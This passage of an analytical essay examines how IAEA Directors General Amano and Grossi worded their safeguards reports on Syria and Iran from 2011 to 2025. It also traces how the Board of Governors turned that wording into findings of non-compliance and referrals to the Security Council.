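### The Board removes the qualifier

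On 26 May 2011, two days after the report, Syria pledged to cooperate with the Director General, but the Board of Governors still adopted a resolution on 9 June. The preamble of that resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), repeats that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The first operative paragraph omits "very likely". In it the Board, citing Amano's report as its basis, treats the "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" as a fact. It finds that Syria breached its safeguards agreement, and was in non-compliance, by building the reactor in secret and withholding the design information.

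Amano had used neither "breach" nor "non-compliance", so the Board supplied the legal terms itself, as it had over Iran in 2005. It also stated as fact what he had called very likely. This was not improper, since a civil court that thinks a disputed event more likely than not treats it as having happened, and a Board that has to make a finding cannot easily find that a state was very likely in breach. But a reader who sees only the operative paragraph cannot tell that the agency had inferred the reactor from images, pumps and particles. The governors did check at least the law, since they cited Articles 41 and 42 of Syria's agreement where Amano had cited 42 and 43.

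The Board could have used the wording of paragraph 19 and found that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion. That would have suited the uncertainty better but the offence less well, because nobody alleged that the reactor had ever held nuclear material, and Syria's duty to declare it arose when it decided to build. The Board expressed a similar idea in the preamble, where it referred to an "absence of confidence" that Syria's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

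Seventeen governors voted for the resolution, six voted against, including China and Russia, and 11 abstained. The 1993 finding on North Korea had 28 votes and the 2005 finding on Iran had 22. Findlay takes this decline as evidence that the Board was becoming more politicised, mainly through the split between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement. He adds that cases had become technically harder, that verification data were ambiguous, and that accused states such as Iran and Syria supported each other. The Syrian case fits all of these explanations, so it is impossible to tell from the vote whether a firmer word than "very likely" would have won over any of the abstainers. In the same resolution, the Board reported Syria to the Security Council under Article XII.C, and the Council took no action.

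Amano could have formally demanded a special inspection in Syria, as Blix did in 1993 for North Korea's suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and its refusal became the violation. If Syria had refused too, the Board could have judged the refusal, which would have been easier to prove than a reactor that no longer existed. Amano sent requests and offered to protect Syria's military secrets during visits, but he did not make the demand. He stated a likelihood instead, which allowed him to reach a finding without access to the site but did not lead Syria to grant access.

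### Iran: "past or current"

"Possible military dimensions" is the agency's name for suspected Iranian work on a nuclear weapon, such as the explosives, the detonators and the missile warhead. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, and much of this work need not involve any. The suspicion rested largely on what the agency called the "alleged studies documentation", more than a thousand pages of reports, drawings, letters and videos that a member state had disclosed to it in 2005. They described the "green salt" project to process uranium, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload. In May 2008 Iran gave the agency a 117-page reply that confirmed some names, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated".

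ElBaradei had reported on these allegations several times. He told the Board in 2008 that the agency had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged studies. He also said it had no information, apart from the 15-page document on uranium metal, that Iran had designed or made the nuclear components of a weapon.

Amano issued his first report on Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), on 18 February. He called the information "broadly consistent and credible" in its technical detail, its dates and the people it named. He wrote that altogether it raised concerns about the possible existence of "past or current undisclosed activities" related to a nuclear payload for a missile, and that some of the activities seemed to have continued beyond 2004.

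Commentators noticed the word "current". Crail's *IAEA Cites Possible Iran Warhead Efforts* says the agency had warned for the first time that Iran might currently be working on a warhead, whereas earlier reports had concentrated on past work. Security Council Report, a research group, also judged in its *March 2010 Monthly Forecast* (2010) that Amano had gone further than previous reports. AFP's *IAEA concerned Iran working on nuclear weapon* (2010) called the language "much more blunt" than ElBaradei's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggested that Amano's leadership might partly account for the change.

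The sentence was blunt mainly by comparison. Amano reported a concern about the possible existence of activities related to a payload, and those three qualifications kept him from stating that Iran was building a warhead. Elsewhere in the report he was as careful about legal terms as ElBaradei had been. Iran did not tell the agency about an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow until September 2009. Amano wrote that its late notice of this plant and of another facility was "inconsistent with" its obligations, which is another way of describing a breach without using the word.

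### The annex of November 2011

In May 2011 Iran offered to receive the agency's questions if Amano first declared earlier issues settled and returned the country to routine inspections. He refused. In September he told the Board that he hoped to set out the basis for the agency's concerns in more detail soon, and he did so on 8 November in a long annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011).

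The report's central judgment is that the information was "overall, credible". The agency based this on the range of its sources, which included more than ten member states, its own satellite pictures and interviews, and Iran itself, and on their agreement about technical content, people and dates. Amano then wrote that the information "indicates" that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, under "a structured programme" before the end of 2003, and that some activities "may still be ongoing". He did not state as the agency's own finding that Iran had had a weapons programme. The conclusions about Iran's activities follow only if the information is true, and "overall" allows that some of it may be false.

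In the annex Amano varied the strength of his wording from topic to topic. He called the fast detonators that Iran had developed "a matter of concern", but conceded that they had non-nuclear uses, "albeit few". He had "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with an explosives system. The agency had confirmed by three routes, including the expert himself, that this man was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make industrial diamonds. Member states had reported that Iran built a large steel chamber at the Parchin military complex for explosive tests that imitate the start of a nuclear detonation. Amano called such tests "strong indicators of possible weapon development", where "strong" describes the indicators and "possible" the weapon development. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but not the building now under suspicion.

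Amano reserved "particular concern" for computer studies that Iran had allegedly carried out in 2008 and 2009, modelling how the core of a nuclear device would behave under compression. The agency could not see what use such studies would have except for a nuclear device. Iran claimed that the documents were forged, but Amano thought they were too extensive and complex for that to be likely.

The most explicit grading is in a table at the end of the annex, where the Secretariat compared six possible payloads for the redesigned missile (biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse, satellite and nuclear) with features of the design, such as its dimensions, its several detonators and its ability to explode in the air. It rated each combination as likely, possible, unlikely or impossible. It concluded that it could rule out any non-nuclear payload that might also be expected to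 explode in the air. Iranian officials had agreed in 2008 that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme.

The Secretariat first presented the table to member states at a technical briefing in February 2008, when ElBaradei was Director General, so the department was already grading probabilities under him and showing the results to governments privately. Amano put the analysis in a written report, which the Board made public ten days later. Some of the information was newer, including documents that linked the uranium project to the missile project, a link the agency had been unable to demonstrate to Iran in May 2008. But a good part of the difference between the two men lies in what they were willing to publish.

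The annex's evidence was much weaker for the years after 2003 than for the years before. According to member states, senior Iranian officials had stopped the programme "rather abruptly" late that year, and Amano acknowledged that the agency had less information about what followed. He mentioned later experiments with a smaller version of the explosives system, "albeit in connection with non-nuclear applications". He attributed the information about computer studies to two member states, and the information about continued work on a neutron source, which would start the chain reaction in a bomb, to one. Outsiders could not check any of this. The words "may still be ongoing" accurately described such evidence, but they were also the words that mattered most to governments deciding whether Iran was a present danger.

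Commentary on the report dropped much of that caution. Simon Henderson, in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2011), written for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy on the day of the report, called the report a "damning indictment". His subtitle referred to "credible" evidence of "continuing" work on a bomb, whereas Amano had applied "credible" to the information as a whole and had written only that some activities might be continuing.

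The report contains no new accusation of breach, partly because the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and the Security Council had imposed sanctions, so another accusation would have added nothing in law. Another reason was that the agency had not detected nuclear material in the alleged studies, so it was doubtful whether they broke the safeguards agreement. Amano instead wrote of "serious concerns" and said that without Iran's cooperation the agency could not give credible assurance that there was no undeclared nuclear material in the country.

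On 18 November the governors adopted a resolution expressing "deep and increasing concern". It was the eleventh on Iran since 2003, counting from the list in IAEA (2012). Thirty-two governors voted for it, Cuba and Ecuador voted against, and Indonesia abstained. The majority was far larger than the one on Syria five months earlier, but the Board did far less this time, making no new finding and setting Iran no deadline. Nearly every governor could again accept the word "concern".

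### The road map and the final assessment

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached an agreement in Vienna with the European Union and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed a separate "road-map" for clarifying the outstanding issues, including the possible military dimensions.

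Under the road map, Iran had to provide written explanations by 15 August, the agency had to put any further questions by 15 September, and both sides had to finish their exchanges by 15 October. Amano then had to give the Board a "final assessment" by 15 December. In the Vienna agreement, the six powers had promised to submit a resolution to the Board after that, "with a view to closing the issue". Iran had long demanded that the issue be closed, and the powers needed it settled before the rest of the agreement could take effect.

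Amano delivered the assessment, GOV/2015/68, on 2 December. He wrote that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as "a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some after that. These had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

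He also left several points unresolved. According to Findlay, Amano reported that Iran had not cooperated enough to settle certain concerns, that the agency had been unable to verify what had happened at Parchin, and that it found some of Iran's civilian explanations for dual-use technology implausible. Yet he used neither "breach" nor "serious concerns", the phrase he had used in 2011 and ElBaradei had used in 2003. Most unusually, in Findlay's view, he did not indicate that the agency would keep investigating the open questions.

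Amano was more certain of the facts about Iran in his 2015 report than in his 2011 report, but less critical of them. In 2011 he wrote that credible information indicated a programme, and that this caused serious concern. In 2015 he stated as the agency's own assessment that Iran had made a coordinated effort, but he did not express serious concern.

The road map explains much of this. In his earlier reports, Amano measured Iran against its safeguards agreement and the Security Council's demands. This time he had to assess the outcome of a list of steps, some of them the agency's own, which both sides had completed on schedule. He had signed the road map himself, so calling the process inadequate would have meant partly criticizing his own agreement. A Director General who is still dissatisfied with a state normally tells the Board that he will report again, as Amano had done with Syria for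 more than a year, but the road map set a fixed date and allowed for only one final assessment. "Serious concern" is an awkward phrase in a document meant to be the last on its subject, because governors would ask what he intended to do about it.

Part of the wording has a less political explanation. Iran's work had mostly ended 12 years before, the agency had found no diverted material, and "breach" had never fitted studies that involved no such material. This justifies omitting "breach" but does not explain why Iran's incomplete answers, which had helped to justify "serious concerns" in 2011, no longer did so in 2015, when Amano judged some of them implausible.

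The Board adopted its resolution on 15 December without a vote. The governors noted that both sides had carried out the road map on time and wrote that the resolution "closes the Board's consideration" of the matter, but they did not declare the issues resolved. They also asked Amano for quarterly reports on Iran under the new agreement, and for a report at any time if he had "reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern". The Director General therefore kept his discretion to raise concerns, and the agency returned to related questions in 2019.

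Amano's wording is unlikely to explain the closure, because the six powers had promised it in July, five months before he reported. A harsher report might have embarrassed them, and a finding of recent weapons work would probably have stopped them, but otherwise the Board's decision depended on the agreement. His wording made that decision easier to defend.

### Plain speaker or Washington's man

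Western governments supported Amano's candidacy in 2009, and he won the Board's vote that July by the narrowest possible margin over Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. In October, before he took office, the American mission in Vienna sent Washington a cable about its talks with him, which WikiLeaks published in 2010. According to the cable, Amano had told the ambassador that he would have to make concessions to the developing countries, which correctly required him to be fair-minded and independent, but that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, from senior appointments to the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme.

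Critics read the reports of 2010 and 2011 in this light. Within three months of taking over, Amano raised the possibility of current warhead work. Within two years he published allegations that came largely from other governments' intelligence, at a time when the United States wanted more pressure on Iran. The 2015 report can be read the same way, because Amano closed the file when Washington wanted it closed.

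Amano's defenders can reply that the cable is an American diplomat's paraphrase of a man who had just won a close election with American help, and that diplomats like to report that their candidate is friendly. In the same passage, Amano accepts that he must be independent. His defenders can also point to the staff and the evidence, since the department that assessed Iran's missile payload for ElBaradei in 2008 was still doing the analysis in 2011. They see Amano as the more technical of the two, because he reported what his experts thought and how sure they were, while ElBaradei had tried to manage what governments would do with the information.

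The Syrian reports help somewhat in choosing between these views. Washington had been publicly certain since 2008 that the Dair Alzour site was a reactor, so if Amano had simply been adopting American positions, he had no reason to repeat ElBaradei's "cannot be excluded" through most of 2010. In May 2011 he also kept ElBaradei's rebuke, writing that the agency regretted the late arrival of information about the site and that "force was used" before it could establish the facts. This criticized both Israel and the governments that had held the information back. He supported his conclusion with evidence that others could examine, and his grade of "very likely" matched that evidence.

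Amano's handling of Iran is harder to defend. He chose to publish the annex in November 2011, and nothing obliged him to do so then rather than a year earlier or later. He graded the evidence in it carefully, but that does not explain the timing. Technical considerations alone also cannot explain why he dropped the phrase "serious concerns" four years later. His wording suited American policy in both 2011 and 2015, but in 2015 it also suited Iran, Russia and China, and no governor called for a vote against closing the item.

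## Iran, 2019 to June 2025: Grossi's comprehensive report

The Board closed its discussion of Iran's suspected weapons work in December 2015 but asked the Director General to report again if he saw "an issue of concern". The agreement behind that decision began to fail in May 2018, when President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it, and in July 2019 Iran started to exceed its limits. Amano died the same month. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who became Director General in December 2019, inherited new questions about uranium at places Iran had never declared. He reported on them for more than five years before the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, on 12 June 2025. His main report before that vote was unusual because the governors had told him what to assess.

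### Four places Iran had not declared

Some of the leads came from Israel, whose agents took an archive on Iran's old weapons work out of Tehran in 2018. That September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. From November, commercial satellite images showed the agency that somebody was scraping and landscaping the ground there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found man-made uranium particles. In 2020 they found more at Varamin and at a site the agency calls Marivan. They did not go back to Lavisan-Shian, a fourth location, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

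Grossi's quarterly report of 26 February 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), shows where each question stood shortly before the comprehensive report.

| Site | What the agency thought Iran had done there | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilled a disc of uranium metal into flakes and processed them chemically | "No longer outstanding" since January 2022 |
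| Marivan | Carried out explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | "No longer outstanding" since 2023 |
| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for processing uranium ore, 1999 to 2003 | Open |
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both | Open |

Grossi had dropped the question of Lavisan-Shian even though his staff had concluded that Iran used undeclared uranium there. He explained that further efforts were unlikely to succeed because Iran had provided so little information and had flattened the site. On Marivan, he accepted a "possible explanation" for the particles but kept his view of the explosive tests. In both cases he had only stopped asking, and he added "at that stage" so that he could raise the questions again. Iran later cited both decisions as proof that he was reviving settled matters.

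By 2025 the agency also could not account for some of the uranium from metal-making experiments that Iran had run at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the early-notice rule for new plants that it had accepted in 2003. Iran regarded the rule as a voluntary measure tied to the 2015 agreement, but Grossi answered that it was a legal obligation that Iran could not suspend on its own. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors. Grossi criticised this even though he accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it, writing that Iran had used the right in a way that "directly and seriously" affected inspections.

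### The Board sets the question

The Board adopted five resolutions on these issues between June 2020 and November 2024. In November 2022 it called action by Iran "essential and urgent", as it had in September 2003. A finding of non-compliance came two years after the 2003 resolution and almost 31 months after the 2022 one.

Grossi's central sentence hardly changed in that period. In September 2022 he wrote that the agency was "not in a position to provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful" (The News International, *Iran says UN nuclear watchdog report 'baseless'*). In June 2024 he told the governors that Iran had to resolve the outstanding issues before he could give that assurance (UN News, *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access*, 2024). The Board heard this for more than two years without making a finding. Grossi's inability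 to give assurance was therefore not enough by itself to make the governors act, although paragraph 19 allows them to act on an inability to verify.

In June 2024 the governors warned that they might need a "comprehensive and updated assessment" from the Director General if Iran still failed to cooperate. On 21 November they requested it. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) reproduces the resolution, which asked Grossi to assess the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material, give a full account of Iran's cooperation, and address the agency's ability to verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. The Board would need these facts for a finding under either Article XII.C or paragraph 19. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the resolution, told the governors that the assessment would let them consider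 further steps, "including potentially making a finding under Article 19". Nineteen governors voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 12 abstained.

The request interfered with Grossi's diplomacy. He had been in Tehran the week before, discussing whether Iran would stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. After the vote, Iran ordered the start-up of many advanced centrifuges. Iran later maintained that it had agreed to his initiative and that the Board had obstructed it.

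The governors had therefore chosen the subject, the legal test and the deadline. The Board's rules did not allow Grossi to refuse, but he still had some choice in how he answered. The Board's demands on Iran concerned two sites, while its request to him covered "past and present outstanding issues". The drafters had taken that phrase almost word for word from the title the IAEA used at the time for Amano's final assessment of 2015. Grossi read the phrase broadly and wrote about all four sites.

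Grossi also used the time the Board had given him. The Board wanted the assessment for its March 2025 meeting "or at the latest by spring". In February he only quoted that request. In April he returned to Tehran as the United States and Iran were beginning talks on a new agreement, and his head of safeguards was there on 28 May. He delivered the report on 31 May, nine days before the Board met.

The arrangement resembled a court's order for an expert report, in which the judges set the question and the expert finds the facts. Unlike most judges, though, the sponsors had announced beforehand which verdict they were considering. Grossi found the facts and chose the wording in which the Board received them, but the governments that had requested the report decided whether to turn those facts into a case.

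### The conclusions of 31 May

The comprehensive report, GOV/2025/25, and the quarterly one are both titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). The comprehensive report's main conclusion was that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and "other possible related locations" were "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme". Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quoted this conclusion the same day. Grossi wrote that Iran had carried out the programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared nuclear material in some of its activities.

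Nine of the report's 22 pages deal with these three sites and Turquzabad. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, identify the new details. At Lavisan-Shian in 2003, Iranian scientists used uranium metal to make neutron sources for a bomb and tested them in scaled-down implosion systems. At Marivan, Iran exploded four full-size hemispherical systems and planned a "cold test", a trial of a complete device with no weapon-grade uranium in it. Iran closed the Varamin plant in late 2003 or 2004 and sorted its contents into 13 containers, five of which it regarded as essential. Nuclear material and equipment from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad.

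Grossi took the word "structured" from Amano's 2011 report, which had connected the programme to a nuclear explosive device, but in his widely quoted sentence he wrote only of a "nuclear" programme. Iran called the claim unsubstantiated and complained that it was hearing it for the first time. The link between these sites was new, although the phrase was not. Albright and colleagues find "structured" misleading because, in their view, Iran continued its weapons work after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form. They also complain that Grossi never named the Amad Plan, the crash programme to build a bomb, and left out most of its roughly 15 other sites.

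How Grossi justified the conclusion matters as much as the adjective. iNFOnews' *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says* quotes the report's finding that Iran's "lack of answers and clarifications" had "led the agency to conclude" that the sites belonged to one programme. In his statement to the Board on 9 June, Grossi instead credited a technical evaluation of all the available information (IAEA, 2025). Amano had made a similar move over Syria in 2011, when he stopped treating silence as a reason to wait. The wording of Grossi's statement was safer, because a state's silence can justify relying on the available evidence but cannot replace missing evidence.

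Grossi was more reassuring about the present. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) quotes his finding of "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme. The precedent is ElBaradei's statement of November 2003 that there was "no evidence" of a link to a weapons programme, but Grossi's wording was more cautious. He limited his finding to the present and to a "structured" programme, and used Amano's 2015 phrase "no credible indications" instead of the word "evidence". He noted that Iran's leaders called nuclear weapons incompatible with Islamic law, but expressed concern about former officials' statements that Iran was able to make them.

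Grossi could not establish where the old material had gone. Iran might have used it up, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. He did not know where Iran had taken the items it removed from Turquzabad in 2018, or where they were now, and some uranium from the laboratory experiments was still missing. The experiments had produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared natural uranium metal, far too little to make a bomb, so the missing part mattered mainly as a sign that Iran's declarations were incomplete.

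### What the "serious concern" was about

Grossi used his strongest adjective, "serious", for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which he wrote "continues to be a source of serious concern". In the same sentence he acknowledged that safeguards do not prohibit such enrichment, and pointed out that no other state without nuclear weapons was producing and accumulating this material. He repeated the phrase when he presented a separate report of the same day on the 2015 agreement, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The stock of this uranium stood at 408.6 kilograms on 17 May, 133.8 more than in the February report, according to AFP's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). Soldier of the Pen's *Serious concern* (2025), a post on the blog of a former member of the Department of Safeguards, noted that by the agency's measure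 this was enough for nine weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Grossi also used the phrase when he reported that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask. He wrote that this raised "serious concerns regarding Iran's spirit of cooperation".

Grossi was direct about the undeclared sites, writing that the agency "concludes that Iran did not declare" material and activities there (quoted in Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*). In his speech on 9 June he used neither "breach" nor "non-compliance". Iran's failure to declare broke a rule, so he could state it as a fact and leave the Board to classify it legally. No rule forbade the enrichment, so he could only say how grave he thought it was.

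### From the report to the resolution

On 12 June the Board adopted another resolution titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (Murphy, 2025) gives the vote as 19 in favour, three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions.

| Subject | Grossi, 31 May and 9 June | The Board, 12 June |
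|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Iran "did not declare" material and activities | Notes this in the preamble |
| Old programme | "Undeclared" and "structured", until the early 2000s | Notes this "with concern" in the preamble |
| Present programme | "No credible indications" of an undeclared structured one | Does not mention this |
| Cooperation | "Less than satisfactory" | "Many failures" since 2019, which constitute non-compliance |
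| Missing material | Cannot tell whether it is still outside safeguards | Finds that the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion |
| Peaceful purpose | Cannot give assurance | Finds that his "inability" raises questions for the Security Council |
| Enrichment to 60 per cent | "Serious concern" | Notes his "serious concern" in the preamble |

The governors based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" about the undeclared material, rather than on the old programme, which was the report's main conclusion. Using the old programme would have been difficult because the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 for its earlier concealment and had closed the weapons file in 2015. The narrower charge was also easier to prove, since the agency's own samples had raised the questions and Iran had answered them in its own letters. Blix had based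 his 1993 case against North Korea on refused access for a similar reason.

As in 1993, the Board added the paragraph 19 formula. Iran could point out that the Secretariat had just concluded in its annual statement for 2024 that Iran's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The two statements are compatible because the paragraph 19 formula also covers material that Iran should have declared but did not.

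The Board's ground for involving the Security Council in 2025 was new. In 2005 it had written that Iran's activities raised questions within the Council's competence. In 2025 it wrote that the questions arose from "the Director General's inability", as stated in his report, to give assurance about Iran's programme. Grossi had been repeating the same sentence since 2022, and it now became one of the grounds of a formal finding. The Director General's own wording carried more legal weight than in any of the earlier cases.

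In a speech published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the resolution's sponsors told the Board that Grossi's report "speaks for itself". But their summary strengthened his statement that Iran "did not declare" its activities, saying instead that it had "refused to declare" them. Both the speech and the resolution left out his finding about Iran's present activities.

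Summaries of Grossi's report quickly lost its distinction between two groups of sites. The report counted Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan as parts of the programme, and Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as places where Iran had failed to declare material or activities. The groups differed because the agency thought Iran had only planned to use nuclear material at Marivan, and because Turquzabad was a store from 2009, after the programme had ended. In his speech of 9 June, however, Grossi applied both conclusions to Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles. The resolution applies both to Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The discrepancy probably changed nobody's vote.

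The Board referred to "the report required under Article XII.C", so it accepted that a finding of non-compliance obliged it to report to the Security Council, but it left the report's timing and content for later. Diplomats expected that a second resolution would be needed, as in 2005 and 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Albright and colleagues had argued for going to the Security Council at once. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement but had advised against any resolution while the United States and Iran were talking.

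The votes give a rough measure of the report's influence. The Board had the same 35 members when it requested the comprehensive report in November 2024 and when it found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, though not all of them voted. Both resolutions passed 19 to three, with one fewer abstention in June, so the sponsors gained no supporters after the report. But a finding of non-compliance is much more serious than a request for a report, and some of the 19 might not have supported it on the basis of the older, less detailed reports. If the comprehensive report affected the vote, it did so by keeping that majority together.

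### Mediator, interviewee, candidate

Grossi promoted diplomacy as well as reporting. In his speech of 9 June he said that he had spent months in "active consultations" with Iran and the United States to support their negotiations. The week before, he had met the Iranian foreign minister in Cairo. After giving the governors the grounds for a finding, he told them he was convinced that only a diplomatic solution would work. RFE/RL headlined its report *IAEA's Grossi Calls On Iran And US To Work Together* (2025). ElBaradei had also wanted to protect diplomacy, but in 2005 he argued privately against a finding, whereas Grossi did not ask the governors in his speech to postpone theirs.

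In interviews, Grossi tends to give an alarming figure and then a caution. He told the Associated Press later in 2025 that Iran's stock of enriched uranium could allow it to build as many as 10 bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). Headlines usually have room only for the figure. Iran complained in June 2025 that his media interviews were drawing the agency away from its technical role. He can also be conciliatory. In September, he told the Board that the agency had a duty to listen to Iran's concerns (IAEA, 2025).

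Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the Board's vote. On 17 June, in the interview that caused him most trouble, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to move towards a nuclear weapon. This sounded like a retraction to people who knew only the headlines of early June, but he had written much the same on 31 May, when he reported "no credible indications" of a current programme.

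Grossi was also thinking about his next job. In its early June post, Soldier of the Pen remarked that he was getting the visibility he wanted for a campaign to become UN Secretary-General. Argentina nominated him that November, while he was still running the agency, for a term beginning in January 2027. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a candidate, so he may have written with them in mind. But a candidate who thought only of their votes would have written as blandly as possible, and perhaps given fewer interviews, because the five wanted different things. The United States, Britain and France had sponsored the June resolution, while Russia and China opposed it.

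### Did he exceed his mandate?

Iran replied to the report within three days in an 18-page note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran argued that the Director General had "neither the right nor even the obligation" to call a lawful activity a matter of concern, and that the IAEA "is not a judiciary body". It also argued that no agency document limits the level of enrichment and that all the material was under monitoring.

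The former safeguards official gave this some support. In Soldier of the Pen's *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), he writes that "Iran may have a point" here, because the agency's mandate covers only verifying safeguards agreements and carrying out Security Council instructions. He adds that nobody should take the Director General's public remarks as the view of the Department of Safeguards. He rejects the rest of the argument because inspections alone do not remove the cause for concern while the agency cannot conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

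Iran's objection is weaker than it looks, because both the Board's 2015 request and its rules of procedure call for the Director General to raise serious matters. Enough material for nine bombs, a short enrichment step from weapon grade, is surely serious. Iran would have had a stronger case if it had objected only to where Grossi raised the matter. He already covered enrichment in a separate report on the 2015 agreement, and repeating it in a report on safeguards obligations made it harder to tell what Iran had broken from what worried him. The governors kept the two separate by noting his concern but making no finding on enrichment.

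Iran also argued that the Board had closed all these matters in 2015. The Arms Control Association answers that Grossi was accounting for nuclear material, a duty that does not lapse with time, and was not reopening the investigation of weapons work. That is true of the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, but Grossi also described implosion tests that, as far as the agency knew, used no nuclear material. He needed the Board's November 2024 request to report on those tests, and it was broad enough to cover them.

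Iran also disputed the sources, saying the evidence was forged and came from Israel, and blamed sabotage for the uranium particles. The agency found the particles in its own samples, so this part of the case did not depend on Israel. But particles show only that uranium was present. Grossi needed documents to link three sites to one programme, and his critics had more of a case for demanding to see those.

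Iran's strongest complaint was that the agency had never asked it about several of the new claims, including the neutron sources and the cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin, before publishing them. Iran had been given more than five years to offer a credible explanation for the particles, but it had 12 days between the report and the vote to answer the new claims. The Board's finding was about cooperation, so it did not rely directly on the untested claims. Iran's complaint that it had no hearing is somewhat at odds with its position that the agency has no judicial role, but a report that leads to a finding of non-compliance should still give the state a chance to respond first.

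### Whether the report was a pretext

In its note of 3 June, Iran had already called the expressions of concern an excuse to create artificial alarm. After the attacks, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei made a much more serious charge. He told Grossi that his CNN interview came too late, and said that Western governments had used what he called Grossi's biased report to produce a resolution, which Israel had then used as its final pretext for war.

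Grossi replied, in an interview with Al Jazeera, that his report could hardly be the basis for military action, which is a political decision. The timing supports him on the cause of the attack. Israel cannot have prepared a campaign of that size in the day after the vote, and Soldier of the Pen had written in early June that Israel had planned an attack for May and postponed it.

Even if the report served as a pretext for the attack, it did not necessarily cause it. When Netanyahu announced the attack, he said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. That number follows from the agency's quarterly figures and its own measure of how much material a bomb requires. He could make this claim without the word "non-compliance" or any reference to the structured programme of the early 2000s. Grossi would have had to publish the size of the stockpile in any case, as he and his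 predecessors had done every quarter. But he could choose how prominently to say that he had no sign of a current weapons programme. He put this in the report, left it out of his speech to the Board on 9 June, and said it on television after the bombing had begun.

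## Iran after the attacks, June 2025 to November 2026: "not able to conclude"

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion. Inspectors were still measuring Iran's declared uranium at the time, and the doubt concerned old material at places Iran had never declared. Israel attacked the next day, and by the end of the month the agency had no inspectors left in the country. The doubt then also covered the declared uranium, including the stock enriched to 60 per cent that Grossi had called a "serious concern". He now had to report a gap in knowledge that the attackers, the agency's own safety decisions and Iran's refusals had all helped cause.

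### Who kept the inspectors out

The agency stopped its inspections on 13 June, with Iran's agreement, because the attacks had made them unsafe. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

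In the IAEA's report of 3 September 2025, Grossi treated these causes separately. He called the withdrawal "necessary given the overall security situation" and Iran's suspension of cooperation "deeply regrettable". Whatever the cause, he wrote, the agency would not be able to give "any conclusion or assurance" about Iran's programme until safeguards fully resumed. Since 2022 he had told the Board only that he could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The new statement was broader because it also covered material that his staff had been measuring until June.

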